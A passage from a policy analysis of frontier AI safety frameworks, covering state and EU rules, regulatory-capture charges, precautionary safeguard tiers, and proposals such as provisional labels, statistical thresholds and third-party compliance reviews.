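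Illinois's law, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor from having a financial interest in the developer. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations, and the developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. The framework and audit duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California, New York and Illinois laws together amount to a national standard in practice, since developers operate in all three states.

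Illinois also directly addresses voluntary measures, but only for disclosures. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in what they publish about their models, and the state offers no reward for doing so.

Both laws give developers a reason to keep precautions out of their frameworks. A developer that promises in writing to apply a stricter tier whenever it is uncertain can be penalized for failing to do so, while one that takes the same precaution without promising it can stop at any time, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. Illinois's audits do not remove this incentive, because the auditor checks what the law and the framework require.

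Another clause works in the opposite direction. Both states require a framework to cover how the developer incorporates "industry consensus best practices". If most leading developers treated a failed rule-out as a reason for stricter safeguards, the others would have to explain how they handled that practice. This would put pressure on developers that ignored it, but wouldn't require them to adopt the safeguards.

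The European Union comes closest to making precaution part of compliance. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them a voluntary way to meet those duties. Providers choose their own risk tiers but must define them in advance, which CSET considers critical because it stops a provider from loosening its standards just before a release.

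The code also requires the assessment before release to include a safety margin for gaps and limitations in the tests, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A provider therefore cannot simply treat inconclusive results as reassuring. The code came out a week before ChatGPT agent, and under the code's approach some of the caution that OpenAI presented as voluntary could have counted as ordinary compliance. But providers still choose their own tiers, so they may be applying the margin to a standard that is too low.

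The US federal government responded more to the danger that Mythos Preview revealed than to the example Anthropic set. Amodei argued in June 2026 that the model had helped make the risks "undeniable" and that transparency laws were not enough. On June 2, an executive order asked companies to submit models for 30 days of safety testing before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that lobbying had reduced the period from 90 days. It also reports that OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If so, the restriction is weak evidence of OpenAI's own caution, because a careless company might have agreed to the same request.

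### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would damage startups. He was alleging regulatory capture, in which a company bends public rules to its own advantage. In Denicolò's model, a company could do this by over-complying.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has supported laws that spare small companies. According to Lawfare, he says SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though startups dispute that such exemptions protect them. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act partly supports the startups. Its framework requirement applies only to large developers, but any company that trains a model with enough computing power must publish a basic report on it and notify the state of serious incidents. But very few startups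 can afford to train a model that large, so the direct burden on them is small.

Anthropic has also published research on how its classifiers work, which makes it cheaper for other companies to comply. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have good reason to keep its methods secret or patent them, as DuPont did. Publishing also improves Anthropic's reputation, so it does not prove that the company's motives are pure, but it makes the charge that Anthropic is trying to raise costs for startups less convincing.

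A more plausible concern is that the leading companies have kept the rules weak. The state laws mostly require developers to publish and follow the kind of policies the leaders already had, and let each developer decide what its policy contains. Such laws do little to raise a large rival's costs. They also require little of the companies whose policies served as the model, which is closer to the outcome in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's theory. The accusation of regulatory capture would be stronger if Anthropic persuaded a government to require safeguards that only Anthropic could supply cheaply.

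### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how Anthropic influences its competitors the "race to the top". In his account, one company can show that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for employees, customers and good press will then push others to adopt it. The term does not refer to a race to build safe AI before someone builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is plausible because AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, and a company can lose several of them before it loses any customers. But Amodei doesn't name any company that changed course for this reason, and he has an obvious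 interest in believing it happens.

The same market can also reward weaker safeguards. Amodei has complained that rivals use Anthropic's strict biology filters as a selling point against it. Researchers choosing an employer may admire those filters even if biologists choosing a chatbot avoid them, so competition pushes companies toward stricter or weaker safeguards depending on whom they are competing for.

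Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A precautionary announcement can speed it up further. When OpenAI disclosed that Astra might be Critical, its competitors learned that such a model was within reach, which gave them reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

### Imitation or similar models?

Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies "within a few months". OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic's. Google's framework came out four days before the Seoul summit, where the company promised to have one. Anthropic's example may have helped, but METR was also promoting the idea to the whole industry, and governments were pressing companies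 to adopt it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google announced their 2025 biology precautions even closer together, within about ten weeks between late May and the start of August.

The simplest explanation for the timing is that the companies' models reached similar levels of ability at about the same time. OpenAI had described earlier models as "on the cusp" of High. By June 18, less than four weeks after the release of Opus 4, it was describing new precautions. Anthropic had needed months to prepare its own, so OpenAI had probably started before it saw what Anthropic would do. Google had set its alert threshold in advance, and Deep Think's test results reached it.

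The similar abilities of their models explain why all three companies faced the question that summer, but not why they all chose caution. OpenAI's framework allowed it to release ChatGPT agent with ordinary safeguards, but Anthropic's example may have made that choice harder to defend. The EU's code may have had the same effect, because drafts had been circulating since late 2024.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards also looked alike. Anthropic says that some companies built biology classifiers "in a similar vein" to its own, and it had published its classifier research before it released Opus 4. But two companies worried about the same attacker could develop similar defenses independently. On this evidence, the companies acted when they did mostly because their models had similar abilities, and imitation may explain some of how they responded.

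A clearer test would involve a practice that doesn't depend on a model's capabilities, such as embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this in the fall of 2026. However, according to Amodei, a White House accord soon urged similar steps across the industry. Any companies that followed Anthropic may therefore have been responding to the government. Anthropic was also not always the first to act in cybersecurity, where OpenAI started its trusted-access program two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

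Other developers followed late or not at all. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, eight days before ChatGPT agent, but didn't publish a system card until August. The card described filters for biological and chemical weapons. Meta refused to sign the EU's code. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of an updated reasoning model six days after Anthropic launched Opus 4, so anyone could run it without the developer's filters. DeepSeek's model may have been too weak to need ASL-3 safeguards, but the company published no assessment that would show whether it was.

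## Whether precaution weakens thresholds or sets a norm

Frontier safety policies began with the idea that a developer would measure its models against fixed thresholds and use the results to choose its safeguards. A developer departs from this practice when it applies stricter safeguards without determining that a model has crossed the threshold for them. Critics can argue that this makes thresholds meaningless. Defenders can argue that it replaces them with a better rule, under which a developer applies the safeguards unless it can show that the model doesn't need them.

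### The case that thresholds weaken

The critics' argument depends on four claims. A developer that will apply the stricter tier anyway has less reason to test whether the model requires it. Outsiders cannot check a model's tier label if the developer hasn't determined whether the model meets the threshold. A company that adopts safeguards voluntarily can drop them whenever it chooses. And a company that puts most of its models in a tier has an incentive to weaken that tier's requirements.

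The biology cases give some support to the claim about measurement. Anthropic kept its top models under ASL-3 without announcing whether any of them had crossed the threshold, and its testing moved on to ASL-4. But Anthropic kept looking for an answer, and the available tests could not provide one. Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy, reports in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a well-resourced randomized trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

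OpenAI settled GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity rating within four weeks of imposing precautionary controls. A Critical finding could have forced it to stop developing the model. In biology, by contrast, a model gets High safeguards whether OpenAI determines that it is High or only treats it that way. Precaution therefore seems to discourage measurement mainly where the result would change nothing.

A strict threshold can also distort measurement. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked those capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. A developer that already applies the stricter safeguards loses much less by admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. Precaution therefore removes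 a source of bias, but it also removes a reason to spend money on finding out whether the model has crossed it.

A developer that applies stricter safeguards than its thresholds require still needs to know what its model can do without those safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should test models without safeguards, even if attackers are extremely unlikely to get past them, to prepare for the worst case. Theft of the model's weights is one such case.

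### What a label reveals

An invented example shows how much less informative a label can become under precaution. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models are over a threshold. A developer following a strict rule labels 95 percent of those models and 5 percent of the 700 under it, so about 89 percent of the labeled models are over the threshold. A developer following a precautionary rule labels 99 percent of the models over the threshold and 60 percent of the rest, so about 41 percent of the labeled models are over the threshold.

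| | Strict rule | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models over the threshold that get the label | 285 of 300 | 297 of 300 |
| Models under the threshold that get the label | 35 of 700 | 420 of 700 |
| Chance that a labeled model is over | 89% | 41% |
| Chance that an unlabeled model is over | 2.2% | 1.1% |

Under the strict rule, a customer or regulator who sees the label can be fairly confident that the model is dangerous, whereas a model labeled under the precautionary rule is more likely to be below the threshold than above it. But compared with the strict rule, the precautionary rule reduces the number of dangerous models without the safeguards from 15 to three and makes an unlabeled model half as likely to be dangerous.

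If the precautionary developer labels every model that the strict one would, it also labels 397 others. Of these, 12 are over the threshold, so each has about a 3 percent chance of being dangerous. That is above the safeguards' break-even point of 1.25 percent in the earlier cost example, but well below the 13.75 percent needed when they also blocked $1 billion worth of research.

The developer loses information when it merges the two groups under one label. It could avoid most of that loss by calling 320 models "determined" and 397 "provisional", while still giving both groups the same safeguards. Outsiders would then know that a "determined" model had an 89 percent chance of being over the threshold and a "provisional" model had a 3 percent chance.

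In 2025, OpenAI distinguished models that had reached its High threshold from those it safeguarded as a precaution by writing that it was "treating" the latter as High, but its wording for GPT-6 Astra began to blur that distinction. Specialists can blur it too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's lower weapons threshold as "declared crossed" for Claude Opus 4. The paper describes the declaration as provisional and precautionary, but Anthropic had not declared the threshold crossed, even provisionally.

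Threshold determinations can also be hard to check. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. Anthropic also conceded there that the threshold for novel weapons, read literally, already covers many models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to abstract wording. To tell whether a model "meaningfully" helps an amateur build a bioweapon, someone must first specify how much help counts and which weapons are included. These terms would be just as unclear if developers stopped applying safeguards as a precaution.

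### Withdrawn or diluted safeguards

Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2, and OpenAI did not promise in 2025 to treat the model after ChatGPT agent the same way. Both companies could have withdrawn their biology precautions without breaking a rule, but they kept applying them to their leading models.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its "act as though" clause but kept the ASL-3 safeguards it had built under that clause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. His complaint is fair, but it applies to voluntary policies in general, so it is a poor reason to trust a voluntary threshold more than a voluntary precaution. Critics can at least compare the old and new text of a written policy, whereas they may not notice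 when a company stops taking a precaution it never wrote down.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that after the February revision Anthropic offered "no commitments, only statements of intent". He promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The November pause partly tests his view. It shows that a company can hold back when no commitment requires it to, but Anthropic can also resume releases at its own discretion.

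Three cases seem to support the claim that frequent labeling leads to tiers with weaker safeguards, but the timing fits only one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused fewer dangerous biology requests than the best models did. Frequent labeling cannot explain the other two. Anthropic narrowed the insider protections in ASL-3 before any model ran under it, and OpenAI left a safeguard out of the High tier for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A simpler explanation is that developers weaken a tier's requirements when meeting them is about to become a burden.

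Frequent labeling could still make safeguards less effective later. Karnofsky warns that people who find a safeguard unreasonable may follow its letter but neglect its spirit when implementing it. Staff are more likely to find safeguards unreasonable when a tier covers a company's cheapest models as well as its most capable ones, as OpenAI's High tier for biology now does.

### The case for a norm

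Defenders of precaution expect it to make developers show that a model is safe enough for ordinary safeguards, rather than leaving others to prove that it is dangerous. They also expect precautions that are repeated to become the minimum others demand. In their view, acting early lets developers test safeguards before they need them and keeps uncertain measurements from being an excuse for delay.

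*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to decide whether a model is under a threshold. A developer can compare the threshold with its average estimate of the model's effect or, more strictly, with the upper end of the confidence interval, the range of values consistent with the data. The choice could change the result of Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4. The measured uplift of 2.53 was under Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but the upper end of the reported margin would be about 3.04, above the limit, if the control group's score were exact.

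Anthropic's caution was consistent with the stricter method. The paper adds that an interval overlapping the threshold should lead to more work with a larger sample, so a developer that accepts the burden of proof must still keep measuring.

Developers have accepted that burden only for some dangers. OpenAI accepted it for cyberattacks by users of GPT-5.3-Codex but not for the model's long-range autonomy. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden on the company at every threshold, but version 3 dropped that general rule. So far, developers have been most willing to assume the worst where they had suitable safeguards ready or nearly ready.

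Repeated practice has created something like a minimum standard for safeguards in biology. OpenAI has applied its High safeguards to successive flagship models, and Anthropic, which first adopted ASL-3 in response to uncertainty, now treats it as a minimum. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome this promise because it supports a race to the top, but they worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

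Governments could turn the practice into law. Karnofsky expects regulators to find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does, because policymakers care a lot about feasibility. But no state has yet required the stricter tier when a developer cannot rule out that its model needs it, and a developer that ignores the practice faces little penalty beyond criticism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Three companies follow the practice in one field of risk, which is weaker than an industry norm.

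The cases give much better support to the claim about testing safeguards early. A classifier that works in a research paper is only part of a working defense. Karnofsky says Anthropic then had to build the classifiers into its production systems, rule on customers' requests for exemptions, and get the partners that sell Claude on other platforms to run the same filters, among other things. Many departments had to cooperate, which takes practice, and Anthropic could get that practice before it knew that a model was dangerous.

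Publishing an account of the safeguards also made them harder to relax. Karnofsky writes that when Anthropic's staff discuss changing a filter or granting an exemption, someone often points out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. But he is "pretty uncertain" that resistance to jailbreaks in this one area deserved all the effort it received. Early testing is useful, but it does not show that the company chose the right safeguards to test.

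Precaution has also shortened the delay caused by uncertain measurement, at least when developers choose to use it. OpenAI restricted Astra without waiting for a final result. But it did not provisionally rate the research model behind the July break-in as Critical, although it would have struggled to rule that rating out. Uncertainty still delays action by anyone other than the developer. Karnofsky thinks that if one company slowed down on inconclusive evidence, most people would see it as crying wolf.

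The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The defenders are mostly right that precaution improves protection, because developers in these cases put safeguards in place earlier than they would have if they had waited for proof. But outsiders also learn less, as the critics mostly rightly argue, when the same label covers both dangerous models and models whose danger is uncertain. The invented example suggests that a developer can keep the protection and restore much of the information, and several proposals in the research literature could help.

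### Deadlines and ways down

A deadline would stop a developer from leaving a provisional label in place indefinitely. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a related idea in its model of a developer's defenses. It assumes a reaction time of one month, a placeholder for the developer's own conservative estimate of how long it needs to notice a growing risk and reduce it before it passes the threshold. A developer could choose a deadline similarly, by estimating how much harm might occur while the question stays open. The deadline should be short if the provisional label brings only some of the tier's safeguards, and it can be longer if it brings all of them.

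Requiring a developer to decide by a deadline whether a model is over the threshold would be a mistake in biology, where nine months of work did not settle the question. The developer would have to guess, and commercial pressure would favor guessing that the model was below the threshold. A better rule would let the developer answer "unresolved" but require it to publish, on fixed dates, what it had tested and what evidence would settle the question. If the question was still open after two such reports, the developer would have to treat the model as over the threshold for every purpose.

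Written criteria for stepping down would give developers a reason to keep measuring, since good results could let them leave the stricter tier. Biologists relaxed their rules on genetic engineering after experiments of this kind. But stepping down could require a lot of evidence. Suppose a developer could step down if its model succeeded at some dangerous task less than 5 percent of the time. Ten failures in ten attempts would not be enough, because a model with a true success rate of 30 percent would fail all ten about 3 percent of the time. The upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval would still be 31 percent, and bringing it below 5 percent would take 72 failures in a row. A developer could easily run an automated test 72 times, but Anthropic's planning trial had only eight to ten people in each group.

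### Margins fixed in advance

A developer that sets its margin before testing cannot adjust it to suit the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts define and agree on thresholds while designing a test, so that they are "not debated during evaluation". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* suggests an especially wide margin for models whose weights a developer plans to publish, because the developer cannot withdraw them later. It gives the example of a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert.

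Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for cybersecurity that every company would measure the same way. Their lowest trigger uses the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model would need stronger safeguards if it could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers would fix the number of attempts and the computing budget beforehand. The budget matters because performance rose by up to 59 percent when testers increased it from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of leveling off.

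The statistical rule in this proposal needs repair. To keep one lucky run from deciding the matter, the trigger applies only when the lower end of the confidence interval is above zero. But with the method the paper specifies, the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten attempts gives about 0.25 percent. Requiring a lower end of at least 5 percent would solve this problem:

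| Model | Complete attacks | Lower end of the 95% interval | Above zero? | At least 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | No | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10, in a later evaluation | 26% | Yes | Yes |

The stricter statistical test would have missed GPT-5.5, which may well have been dangerous enough to need safeguards. Testers could reduce such misses by running more attempts. A cautious developer would look at the upper end of the interval instead, and by that standard even Opus 4.6, which had no successes in ten attempts, could not be ruled out.

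Anterola and colleagues contrast OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the company classified as High under a written threshold, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had no cybersecurity threshold. They treat the OpenAI case as a commitment that worked. Yet Anthropic imposed the tighter restriction by keeping its model from the public. The proposed common minimum would have made both responses more predictable while leaving companies free to do more.

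Companies can also reinterpret a margin after the fact. In a 2024 dispute preserved in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic accused Anthropic of setting a score as the ASL-3 threshold in its policy and then treating it as a mere "yellow line". A respondent said that the two sides were using different terms, and that a yellow line meant the score past which Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model had reached the threshold. An outside reviewer would be better placed than either side to settle such a dispute.

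### Outside review

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that independent reviewers check whether a developer follows its own policy. In the most demanding version, an accounting firm and subject experts would examine documents, staff practices and technical systems every year. The developer would publish a summary and delay some actions until it complied in key areas. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also call for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies' safety and security practices.

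Reviewers would also create security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend vetting reviewers, limiting what each can see and recording which files they open.

A yearly review would also be too slow for provisional labels. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within about five months, so a review might come after the company had replaced the model. Homewood and colleagues list reviews triggered by particular events as another option, and a provisional label could trigger one.

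If a developer voluntarily adopts a stricter tier than its policy requires, a compliance review could find it fully compliant even if it applied only half of that tier's safeguards. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which ask whether a policy and its implementation are good enough to control the risk. Voluntary precautions need an adequacy review, or a policy that specifies what the developer must do once it applies the stricter tier's label.

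### A statement of duties

A developer could specify this itself by publishing a short statement with each provisional label. The statement would list the threshold in doubt, the evidence on each side, the safeguards that now apply, any safeguards the developer has omitted and why, and the date of the developer's next decision. If OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.3-Codex, it would have had to explain before release why it was omitting the misalignment safeguards. Its critics could then have argued about the evidence on autonomy instead of what a table meant.

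This is probably the easiest remedy to adopt, because it requires no new tests and no agreement among companies. It would also keep provisional labels separate from determinations. Failing to separate them caused most of the information loss in the invented example. The main obstacle is that laws such as SB 53 give developers a reason to keep such duties out of their frameworks. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by requiring the statement from every large developer that applies a tier provisionally, and by penalizing false or missing statements more heavily than admissions that a safeguard is not yet in place.
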